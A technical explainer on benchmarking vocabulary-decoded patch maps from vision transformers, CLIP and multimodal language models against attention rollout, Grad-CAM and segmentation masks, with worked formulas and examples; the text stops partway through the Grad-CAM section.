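# Benchmarking vocabulary-decoded patch maps against attention rollout, Grad-CAM and segmentation masks

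## What the maps show and what a benchmark can test

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, or patches, and represents each one by a vector of several hundred numbers. Researchers can often decode these vectors into words. Decoding every patch gives a decoded map, which is a grid of scores for how strongly each patch's vector favours one word or class, such as "cat". People then use the grid as a saliency map, meaning a picture of scores that is supposed to show which regions matter to a model's output. Benchmarking a decoded map means comparing it with older kinds of saliency map for the same image and with hand-drawn outlines of the object.

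If a model labels a photograph of a cat on a sofa "cat", we can draw three kinds of map. To make the decoded map, we run each patch's vector through the model's output layer, as if that vector represented the whole picture, and colour the patch by its score for "cat". An attention map uses the weights by which the transformer mixes information between patches. Attention rollout, a common version, multiplies those weights across layers. A gradient map, of which Grad-CAM is the best-known example, traces the final "cat" score back to the internal features that would change it most. On an easy photograph, all three may show a warm-coloured blob over the cat.

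Warm patches mean different things in different maps. In the decoded map for "cat", a warm patch means that the vector there resembles the vectors that the model turns into "cat". *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reading, which is that the map identifies the words the model associates most strongly with each patch. The map doesn't show whether the model used that patch to produce its final answer.

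A warm patch in the attention map means that the model gave the patch a large weight when passing information towards the output. The weight does not show what information was passed, and plain rollout produces the same map whether the object of interest is the cat or the sofa. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026), a study of vision-language models, takes a higher attention weight to indicate a greater contribution from the image when the model generates the object's name. This reading is common, but the weight alone does not fully support it, since a large weight on a small vector changes the output very little. A warm patch in the gradient map means that a small change to the features there would change the "cat" score. Of these maps, only the gradient map starts from the model's answer, but it does not show what would happen if the cat were removed.

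### Patches, tokens and layers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer. The model divides an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into squares of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with $P = 16$ gives 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. The model flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" size), and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a patch token. The model also places one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. The class token corresponds to no part of the image.

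All these tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base size. Each layer does two things. In the attention step every token computes a weight for every token in the sequence, itself included, and takes in a weighted sum of information from them; the Base model does this 12 times in parallel, in units known as heads. A small network then processes each token on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector that was already there, and this addition is the skip connection. In the notation of Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$ is

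$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a$ is what attention brought in and $f$ is what the small network added.

After the last layer, the classifier's output head multiplies the class token by a matrix and produces one score, or logit, per class, which means 1,000 logits for ImageNet, the usual photograph collection for training classifiers. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The head does not use the patch tokens.

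A patch token may not keep representing its own patch of the image. From the first layer on, attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout when training starts, so the model has to learn every spatial relation. Skip connections give some reason to hope that a token from a patch showing a cat retains some information about the cat, but this needs to be checked for each model. Also, in an ordinary classifier the training signal reaches the patch tokens only through the class token, so the training does not directly train them to produce meaningful results when passed through the output head.

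In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), Joseph fed every patch token of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet into a classifier's 1,000-class head, without any further training. The cat patches decoded as "cat" and the toilet patches as "toilet", so the grid looked like a rough segmentation of the scene. However, the same procedure labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel". Joseph also notes that one patch can have several valid labels, a problem that greater accuracy would not remove. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might fairly decode as "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and the 1,000 ImageNet classes are only a makeshift dictionary for such concepts.

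In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) argue against treating this behaviour as a general fact about transformers. They note that a language model's output matrix routinely decodes individual tokens, whereas most image classifiers train the head only on the class token. They found models whose decoded maps scored the background higher than the object.

### Where the method came from

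Decoding tokens in the middle of a network comes from work on language models. A language model ends in an unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. Multiplying a token's final vector by this matrix gives every entry a logit, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities for the next word. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers of GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. In the largest GPT-2, this compares a vector of 1,600 numbers with 50,257 vocabulary entries. The middle layers often gave a sensible guess at the next word, which later layers refined.

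The post offers skip connections as part of the explanation. Each layer changes the vector a little, so there is seldom a reason to switch to a different internal code halfway. But the post also notes that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, lose no information and compute the same answers, while the lens returned nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the method unreliable in practice on the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A blank or garbled decoded map is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

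### CLIP and multimodal language models

A classifier has a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, does without one. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each followed by a linear projection into a shared space. There the model compares an image vector $v$ with a text vector $t$ by their cosine similarity,

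$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert},$$

which is high when the two point the same way. In each training batch of $N$ pairs, the procedure raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ wrong ones; Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768. To classify a photograph, one embeds a short text for each candidate class and picks the closest.

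*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that CLIP's vision-transformer versions produce the image vector by passing the class token through the projection layer. A decoded map for CLIP projects each patch token in the same way and compares it with the vector for a text such as "a photo of a cat". The worry about classifiers applies here too, because training compared whole images with whole captions and never individual patches with words.

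Multimodal language models take an image and text as input and reply in text. LLaVA, which Neo and colleagues studied, joins a CLIP image encoder to an ordinary language model. The encoder turns the image into 576 patch tokens. An adapter, which is a small trained network, converts each one into a visual token, a vector of the size the language model expects. LLaVA places the visual tokens before the user's question and processes the whole sequence together. Because the language model processes the visual tokens, one can use its unembedding matrix to decode them into its full vocabulary instead of a list of classes. The visual tokens don't decode to anything meaningful when they leave the adapter. Neo and colleagues found that they become more readable as they pass through the layers, although LLaVA was not trained for this.

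A language model of this type lets each token draw only on tokens that come before it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that when the visual tokens precede the question, as in most current models, they cannot contain any information from it. The decoded map for "cat" is therefore the same whether the user asks what animal is in the picture or what colour the sofa is. The two answers presumably depend on different patches, so the map alone cannot show which patches either answer used.

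### Localization and faithfulness

A map can be right in two senses. Localization is how well the map matches the object's location, and faithfulness is how well it matches the regions that influence the model's output. The two coincide when a model recognises a cat from the part of the image that shows the cat, so it is easy to forget that they are separate properties.

A classifier can rely on pixels outside the object it identifies. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) documented such a case with PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs in which annotators marked objects with boxes. The study compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools statistics of small local features over the whole image. Their average precision on boats was similar, at 77.2% for the network and 70.9% for the Fisher vector classifier. The study then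 used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output score among the pixels. Most of the relevance fell on the boat for the network, but on the water below it for the Fisher vector classifier. For boats, the average relevance of a pixel outside the box divided by that of a pixel inside it was 0.28 for the network and 1.08 for the Fisher vector classifier.

That finding rests on a saliency map, so it is weak evidence that saliency maps can be trusted. An intervention is better evidence. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, tested both models on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still supported "boat" in the network, while the Fisher vector classifier's evidence was strongly against "boat" and it predicted "aeroplane". This is only one picture, but the paper also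 has a cleaner experiment on horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in the corner, and the Fisher vector classifier had learned to rely on it. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened its "horse" prediction, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

Neither model was a vision transformer, and the Fisher vector classifier has no patch tokens to decode, but the lesson still applies. Suppose a vision transformer recognises boats by the water, and in one photograph the boat covers 30 of the 196 patches and the water 70. A map that marks exactly the 30 boat patches would match the human-drawn mask perfectly but miss everything the model used. The correct map would mark the 70 water patches and have no overlap with the mask. A decoded map could well mark the boat patches instead, because their tokens may decode as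 "boat" even though the class token takes its information from the water.

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often something similar happens in multimodal models. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects and examined the wrong answers, such as "green" for a red traffic light. For each error, they tested whether the correct attribute could be recovered from the visual tokens lying over the object. They estimate that it was recoverable but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These figures depend on a trained probe, a small classifier that takes logit-lens rankings from all layers as its input, so a recoverable attribute may not be visible in a decoded map. The bounds also depend on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the evidence becomes easier or harder to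 see. Still, when the researchers increased the model's attention to the object's region, the share of errors corrected was twice as high where the probe had found the evidence as where it had not, as one would expect if the information was present but unused.

### Which test answers which question

Comparing a map with a human-drawn mask tests localization. The score doesn't depend on the model's output, so an outline from an unrelated segmentation program could score almost perfectly if it were presented as a map of the classifier. A low score is also ambiguous, because the map may be poor or the model may really be using the water to identify boats. These problems matter to someone who wants to know why the model predicted "boat", but not to someone who wants to find objects without paying for annotation, for whom localization is exactly the property to measure.

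Deletion tests faithfulness. One removes patches in the order the map ranks them, reruns the model, and watches the output score. If the map is faithful, the score should fall sooner than it does when patches are removed in random order. Bach and colleagues checked their relevance maps this way. The test needs no segmentation mask, and the water map would easily win in the imagined boat photograph. Choosing what to put in place of the removed patches is hard, though. Bach and colleagues warn that a blurred area can resemble sky, water or cloth, and a blurred patch that looks like water might make "boat" more likely.

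The choice of images also matters. Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens over an object with an average token and found that LLaVA often stopped recognising the object, which is real evidence that those tokens influenced the answer. But they had kept only images where the model named the object in the original and failed to name it once noise covered it. This excluded cases where the model guesses from the surroundings, so we can learn little from their result about how common boat-by-water cases are.

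Randomization tests whether a map depends on what the model learned. Researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, or train a new copy of the model on shuffled labels, and make the map again. If the cat's outline still appears, it came from the photograph (perhaps its edges and contrasts) or from the architecture, and the map is not evidence about the trained model, however well it fits the mask. A map can pass this test without showing what the classifier relied on. In the boat photograph, the hull map and the water map might both disappear under random weights, although the classifier relied on the water and not the hull.

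## Making a map by decoding patches into words

To make a decoded map, we compare each patch's vector with the output head for a classifier, a text vector for CLIP, or the unembedding matrix for a multimodal language model. A contribution map for CLIP also uses the text encoder, but it scores what attention passes on from a patch token, not the token itself.

### A classifier's output head

We run the image through the classifier once and keep the patch tokens from one layer, usually the last. We then treat each of them as if it were the class token. The model normally sends the class token through a final normalization, written LN, which gives the numbers in the vector a standard mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and offset. The output head comes after that. If we do the same to patch token $i$ from layer $l$, its score for class $c$ is

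$$s_i(c) = w_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h_i^l) + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the head's row of weights for that class and $b_c$ is a constant. A model with 196 patches and 1,000 classes gives 196,000 scores. The map for one class consists of its 196 scores, put back in the 14 by 14 grid.

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) studied seven vision transformers in this class space, using five random images per class from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with segmentation masks. One of the seven had no class token feeding its head. It used global average pooling, which means that the model averages its patch tokens and sends the average to the head. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two designs classify about equally well once each has a suitable learning rate, but they have different consequences for the map. If the head is linear and the normalization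 comes before the averaging, then

$$w_c \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{LN}(h_i^L) + b_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(c),$$

where $L$ is the last layer. The image's logit is exactly the mean of the patch scores, so a warm patch really did raise the logit.

In a model that classifies from the class token, however, the patch tokens output by the last layer cannot affect the prediction. The class token takes in information from the patch tokens before that layer updates them, and no later part of the model uses the updated tokens. A map from the last layer therefore decodes vectors that did not affect the prediction, although they may well hold much the same information as the vectors that did.

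Schaffer and colleagues give a theoretical reason for caution about applying the class token's head to patch tokens. For a simplified kind of image, they construct a one-layer transformer whose class token computes the optimal classifier exactly. The class token starts with zeros in every coordinate that the head uses, so its logits come entirely from what attention brings in. A patch token also keeps its own content through the skip connection, and the construction doesn't guarantee that the head is correct for this mixture.

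Even where the patch scores add up to the answer, each score belongs to a token and not strictly to an image region, because attention mixes information between patches. *SAP-ViT* (2026) therefore adds a separate module for tracing results back to the input in its medical image classifier, which predicts from the final patch tokens alone.

### CLIP's text vectors

For CLIP, we replace the row of class weights with a text vector $t$. We put each patch token through the normalization and the projection matrix, $W_{\text{proj}}$, that CLIP uses for the class token, and take the cosine similarity:

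$$s_i(t) = \cos\big(W_{\text{proj}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h_i^l),\; t\big).$$

This lets us make a map for any phrase. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the projected patch vector, so a patch with only a weak trace of "cat" can score as highly as one with a strong trace if their vectors point the same way. The last layer also has the same problem here as in a classifier that uses a class token.

### Splitting CLIP's image vector into contributions

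Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, start from the image vector and work backwards. Because of the skip connections, the final class token is a sum. If we give the class token the index 0 and leave out normalization for the moment, the image vector is

$$v = W_{\text{proj}} h_0^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} W_{\text{proj}}\, a_0^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} W_{\text{proj}}\, f_0^l .$$

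The first term is the class token's starting value, the second is what attention added to it in each layer, and the third is what the small networks added. We can divide the attention term further, because each head takes a weighted sum over tokens:

$$a_0^l = \sum_{k}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,k}\, W_{VO}^{l,k}\, h_i^{l-1}.$$

Here $\alpha_i^{l,k}$ is the weight that the class token gives to token $i$ in head $k$ of layer $l$. The value-output matrix $W_{VO}^{l,k}$ is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies out of a token once it attends to it. Collecting everything that came from patch $i$ and comparing it with the text gives the contribution map:

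$$c_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{k} W_{\text{proj}}\,\alpha_i^{l,k}\, W_{VO}^{l,k}\, h_i^{l-1}, \qquad s_i(t) = c_i \cdot t .$$

The map leaves out the small networks, which work on the class token alone, so their output can't be assigned to any patch. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the networks' additions with their average over ImageNet's validation images. Accuracy fell from 75.25% to 74.12% in the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, and from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smaller ViT-B/16. Doing the same to all but the last four attention layers also reduced accuracy only slightly. The omitted terms therefore do little to distinguish one image from another, but they may still be large, since averaging keeps whatever is the same in every image.

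Normalization depends on the whole class token, not on individual patches. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore record the mean and spread from the actual run, which turns the normalization into a fixed scale and a fixed offset. They merge the scale into the projection matrix and divide the offset equally among the terms. For a given text, the offset adds the same amount to every patch's score, so it cannot change which patches rank highest.

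The first two recipes measure what a patch token holds, whereas a contribution map measures what the token adds to the class token. If a token decodes strongly as "cat" but the class token barely attends to it in any head, it will be warm in the decoded map and close to zero in the contribution map. The reverse can happen in a model that recognises boats by the water around them. A water patch may decode as "water", yet its token may move the image vector towards "boat" after passing through the value-output matrices. The contribution map for "boat" would then show the water, which a decoded map for "boat" could easily miss.

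Unlike cosine similarities, the contribution scores $c_i \cdot t$ sum to $v \cdot t$, the image's unnormalized similarity to the text, apart from the omitted terms. A negative score means that the patch's contribution through attention reduced this similarity.

This makes a contribution map better evidence of what the model used, but it covers only direct effects, as Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge. A patch can also influence the answer by changing other patch tokens in early layers, and the map then attributes that influence to those tokens. In ViT-L/14, most of the direct effects come from the last four of 24 layers, after the tokens have exchanged information about 20 times. A warm patch in the map shows where the class token collected the evidence, which may have come from somewhere else in the picture.

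### The vocabulary of a multimodal language model

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, made decoded maps from LLaVA-1.5 with the logit lens. In this recipe $h_i^l$ is a visual token after layer $l$ of the language model. We multiply it by the unembedding matrix, whose row for word $w$ is $u_w$, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

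$$p_i^l(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot h_i^l)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(u_{w'} \cdot h_i^l)} .$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. We do this at every layer and keep the patch's highest probability for the word:

$$s_i(w) = \max_{1 \le l \le L}\; p_i^l(w).$$

Jiang and colleagues also take the maximum of $s_i(w)$ over all patches as a single "internal confidence" that the object is somewhere in the image, and use it to detect hallucinated objects. For maps they use LLaVA and not InstructBLIP, the other model in their study, because LLaVA's visual tokens keep their correspondence with patches, which is needed to place each score on the image.

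Jiang and colleagues' formula, as printed, has no normalization before the unembedding. *VisLens* (He, Kim and Akata, 2026) includes the language model's final normalization, as the model does when it produces an answer. Normalization can matter a good deal in the middle layers, where the vectors may have a different scale from those at the end. Doubling a vector's length doubles all its logits, so the softmax puts more of the probability on the top word.

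One also has to decide which word to map. In their segmentation experiment, Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA name the object and then mapped that name. If LLaVA calls a wolf a dog, the map is for "dog", and a low score against the wolf's mask may reflect the wrong name rather than a bad map. Using the annotators' label avoids this, but that label may be a word the model would never have chosen.

We can also make a map without choosing a word first. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, label each patch with its single most probable word. To turn these labels into a segmentation, they list keywords for each object (for a bear: "bear", "head", "eye", "nose" and "paw") and colour every patch whose label is on the list. A paw then counts as part of the bear, though a map for the word "bear" might give it a low score. The drawback is that each patch is either coloured or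 not, so a patch where "bear" was a close second looks the same as one where "bear" was very improbable.

### Choices that change the score

Taking the maximum over layers helps when different objects become readable at different depths, but it also gives every background patch many chances to score highly by accident. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a stray peak in any one of the 32 layers is enough to give a patch a high score. Using a fixed layer avoids this, but the layer has to be chosen. Li and colleagues decode at layer 25 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 32 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where meaningful words were most common. Anyone who chooses the layer by how well its maps fit the masks should do so on images not used in the evaluation, because otherwise the decoded map gets an advantage that attention rollout does not have.

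The word a patch decodes to can also depend on the image encoder layer it is taken from. Li and colleagues removed the encoder's later layers, passed the output of the remaining ones through the adapter and the language model, and decoded the visual tokens. On 50 images, words for attributes such as "fur" and "yellow" became more common from about encoder layer 5 and peaked around layer 15, after which names of objects replaced them. A map for "bear" from the middle of the encoder could therefore look like a failure even though its patches sensibly decode as "fur". However, LLaVA's training had fitted the adapter only to the final encoder layer. Li and colleagues argue that the adapter can handle earlier layers because skip connections carry their output to the final layer. This is plausible, but the adapter may still cause some of the blankness in maps from early layers.

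The choice between logits and probabilities can reverse the order of two patches. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "cat" and "kitten". Patch A has logits of 12 for "cat" and 14 for "kitten", and patch B has 8 and 5. Patch A has the higher logit for "cat", but its probability is only 0.12, against 0.95 for patch B. A word's probability depends on the logits of every other word at the same patch, so a patch that clearly shows a young cat can score low for "cat" because "kitten" has a higher logit. Logits and cosine similarities are computed separately for each word, but they can be high for many words at once.

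Words that the model splits into several tokens are also hard to score, because the unembedding matrix has no row for the whole word. Jiang and colleagues use the highest probability among the tokens to measure confidence in an object, and the mean for segmentation. For "hot dog", a patch showing a real dog might give 0.01 for "hot" and 0.60 for "dog". The maximum is 0.60 and the mean is about 0.31, but neither is the probability of "hot dog". Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that tokens shared by several words add noise. He and colleagues also accept a match on any word of a phrase, so a patch that decodes as "fire" counts towards "fire hydrant". In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026), Feucht, Krojer and colleagues test only objects whose names are single tokens. This avoids the problem, but for models in the Qwen3-VL family it excludes 24 of the 80 object categories in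 COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs.

Even a single token can be more or less specific than the mask. Feucht and colleagues show a picture with a mobile phone and a landline. Their map for "phone" marks both. The map for a Chinese word for mobile phones marks only the mobile, and the map for a Chinese word used mostly for landlines marks only the landline.

In a footnote, Gandelsman and colleagues describe another step that can alter a map considerably. Before segmenting, they subtract the average map over all the ImageNet class descriptions. Since the score is an inner product, this is the same as subtracting the average text vector:

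$$s_i(t) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} s_i(t_c) = c_i \cdot (t - \bar{t}),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $t_c$ is the text vector for class $c$ and $\bar{t}$ is the average of those vectors. The texts "An image of a cat" and "An image of a sofa" have most of their words in common, and a patch that pushes the image vector towards every text of this form is warm in all the maps. Subtraction removes that shared part. A warm patch then means "more like a cat than like the average class", so the result depends on the list of classes. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, which presumably makes its average text rather dog-like and takes more away from a map for "dog" than from a map for "boat". For a narrower question, Gandelsman and colleagues subtract one text's map from another's, which shows the areas that make the image more like the first text than the second.

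Finally, the map is much coarser than a human-drawn mask. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes images 336 pixels wide and cuts them into 14-pixel patches, which gives a 24 by 24 grid where each score covers 196 pixels. Jiang and colleagues resize the grid to the size of the image, then apply a threshold to separate object from background. Resizing can smooth the outline, but it cannot recover a cat's tail that is narrower than a patch. Feucht and colleagues score whole patches without resizing the grid, and count a patch as part of the object if more than 10% of its pixels lie inside the mask. Scores from the two procedures are not comparable, because marking a patch that is 15% cat counts as correct under the 10% rule but gets 85% of the patch wrong in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

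Some newer models, such as LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, encode an image both as high-resolution tiles and as a small thumbnail, which produces two grids of visual tokens for the same scene. He et al. use their maps to choose areas to enlarge, so they draw boxes from each grid and combine them in pixel coordinates. A benchmark would need a similar rule for combining the scores from the two grids.

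### Translating the token before decoding

A visual token from an early layer may hold the right information in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot read. VisLens deals with this by training a translator for each layer, a version of the tuned lens. The translator is a small network that adds a correction to the visual token:

$$g_l(h) = h + \mathrm{MLP}_l(h).$$

The correction starts near zero, so training begins from the ordinary logit lens. He and colleagues train the translator to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the word probabilities decoded from $g_l(h_i^l)$ and those decoded from the same visual token at the last layer. The training needs no labels and leaves the main model unchanged. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a translator adds about 0.05% more parameters.

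To make the map, He and colleagues keep only each patch's most probable words. A patch's score is the highest probability among the kept words that match the target, or zero if none match. The map is sparse, which is convenient for cropping but leaves most patches tied at zero, with no order for removing them in a deletion test.

The translator is trained to imitate the last layer, so it also reproduces that layer's mistakes. If the final visual tokens for the sofa decode to "cat", a good translator will give "cat" there too. It's also hard to know how much of the decoded word's meaning was already in the early token and how much the translator computed. In a test on small objects, He and colleagues found the object's name or a synonym in an overlapping patch for 56.7% of objects when decoding before the first language-model layer, and for 58.2% when using the real last layer. This suggests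 that the information is available very early, at least to a trained network.

Feucht and colleagues derive a translation from the model's own weights. They placed random English words on ImageNet photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and decoded the output of every attention head to find those that produced the right word. When they replaced the outputs of the top 10% of heads with average values, the model could no longer do the task. These heads also work on more than text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, forcing them to attend to a bird's wing made the model output "feathers".

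The verbalization lens replaces that forced attention with one matrix. It sums the value-output matrices of the selected heads, a set $\mathcal{O}$, and applies the ordinary logit lens to the result:

$$M = \sum_{(l,k)\in\mathcal{O}} W_{VO}^{l,k}, \qquad p_i(w) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(M h_i)\big)_w ,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. This is an approximation, because it applies heads from late layers to tokens from any layer and skips the processing that would normally follow. In return, it often gives sensible words from the very first layer, where the plain logit lens gives mostly noise.

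CLIP's contribution maps also use value-output matrices, but multiply them by the attention weights from the actual run. The verbalization lens drops those weights, so its map still describes what the visual tokens contain. It shows what the text-reading heads would output if they attended fully to each patch in turn, whether or not they attended to it during the run.

Feucht and colleagues have evidence that this content affects answers. They used an approximate inverse of the matrix to remove "ant" from the visual tokens and add "iPod", and Qwen3-VL-2B then described an iPod resting on a plant stem. However, they made the edit at every layer and across the whole image, and added "iPod" at several times the original strength of "ant". The experiment shows that the model can use this kind of information, but it doesn't test whether the map ranks the patches correctly.

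### Comparing with words in context

The word vectors may also cause errors. The unembedding matrix has one fixed row for "brown", regardless of which object is brown. If a model answers "brown" when asked about a doll, the logit lens can find brown patches but can't distinguish those on the doll from the others.

Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Logit Lens*, use the model's own answer instead. Their method, ContextualLens, lets the model reply and averages the vectors of the answer's $n$ tokens at each layer. It compares that average with each visual token from the same layer and keeps the highest similarity:

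$$s_i = \max_{l}\; \cos\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_{\text{ans},j}^l,\; h_i^l\Big).$$

The answer's vectors can contain information from the question, unlike the visual tokens that precede it, so the map for "brown" can change with the question. Phukan and colleagues show examples in which this map highlights a doll after a question about the doll and a pillow after a question about the pillow. Averaging also works better for answers made of several tokens. It fails for counting, because nothing in a patch showing a car resembles the word "two".

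A patch's similarity to the answer is not evidence that the answer came from that patch. An answer vector for "brown doll" would probably resemble the doll's visual tokens even if the model had guessed the colour from the rest of the room.

Phukan and colleagues also have a version that returns a single box. It averages the visual tokens inside every possible rectangle (90,000 of them in a 24 by 24 grid) and picks the rectangle whose average is closest to the answer. The box is useful for showing a reader where the evidence is, but it can't be used in tests that need a full ordering because it doesn't rank the patches inside it.

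In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compare visual tokens with a large stock of words in context. They ran 2.99 million short captions through the language model and stored the vector of every token at eight layers. For each visual token, LatentLens finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity and returns the captions they came from. A patch on a tower might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The match may come from a different layer than the visual token. Visual tokens entering the language model most resemble text vectors from layers 8 to 16, which helps explain why comparing visual tokens with the unembedding matrix works so poorly in early layers.

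With GPT-5 as the judge, Krojer and colleagues counted 68% of visual tokens as interpretable with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens, averaged over 15 models and their layers. These figures do not measure localization, because the judge accepted a visual token if any of its five best words described something visible in the patch, something related to it, or something elsewhere in the image. "Cat" could therefore pass for a patch of sofa. LatentLens also returns descriptions of a patch rather than scores for a chosen word, so a benchmark would need an extra step, such as scoring each patch by its highest similarity to any stored vector for "cat". That score would depend on which captions were in the collection.

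## Making the attention and gradient maps to compare against

Only some of the attention and gradient maps we compare with a decoded map depend on the word we ask about. Switching from "cat" to "dog" changes both a decoded map and a Grad-CAM map, but raw attention and attention rollout in an image encoder give exactly the same grid for both words.

### Raw attention and attention rollout

To make a raw attention map, we run the image through the model once and take the weights that the class token gives to the patch tokens in the last layer. Averaging over the $K$ heads gives patch $i$ the score

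$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_i^{L,k}.$$

No class appears in this formula, because the model computes these weights before it computes any logit.

By the last layer, the token at a sofa patch may hold a good deal of information about the cat, so a large weight on that token can put the warm spot in the wrong place. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the heads in each layer to get one attention matrix $A_l$, whose rows hold the weights that each token gives to all the others and to itself. To allow for the skip connection, they mix this matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$. They then multiply across the layers:

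$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1 .$$

The map is the class token's row of $R$, without the entry for the class token itself.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens, in the order class token, cat patch, sofa patch. Suppose that the first layer's attention matrix and the class token's row in the second layer are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (A_2)_{\text{class}} = (0.2,\; 0.2,\; 0.6).$$

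Raw attention from the last layer gives the sofa 0.6 and the cat 0.2. But in the first layer, the sofa token gave 0.8 of its attention to the cat patch. Adding the skip connections gives

$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0.9 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (\hat{A}_2)_{\text{class}} = (0.6,\; 0.1,\; 0.3).$$

The cat's rollout score is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.39$, and the sofa's is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.25$. The other 0.36 stays with the class token. Rollout therefore ranks the cat first, whereas raw attention ranked the sofa first.

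Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text, and their results give only weak support for using it on photographs. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out each input word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller on a pretrained sentiment classifier, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

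The calculation also leaves out most of the model, including what each head copies out of a token and the small networks between attention steps. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, add that rollout can't tell evidence for a class from evidence against it. A review, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), makes similar criticisms but also says that rollout ignores skip connections. That is wrong for the original version, which includes them but crudely gives each one a weight of one half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrix describes, not for how the model's vectors change.

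Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the maximum flow to each input token. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the second power for rollout, so Chefer and colleagues left it out of their experiments.

### Grad-CAM in a convolutional network

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over the image. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, each responding to some pattern such as an ear. Each position in a grid still corresponds to a position in the image.

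For a class $c$ with logit $y_c$, we first compute how much a small increase in each feature map $F^k$ would raise the logit, averaged over the grid's $Z$ positions. This average is the feature map's weight. We then add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero:

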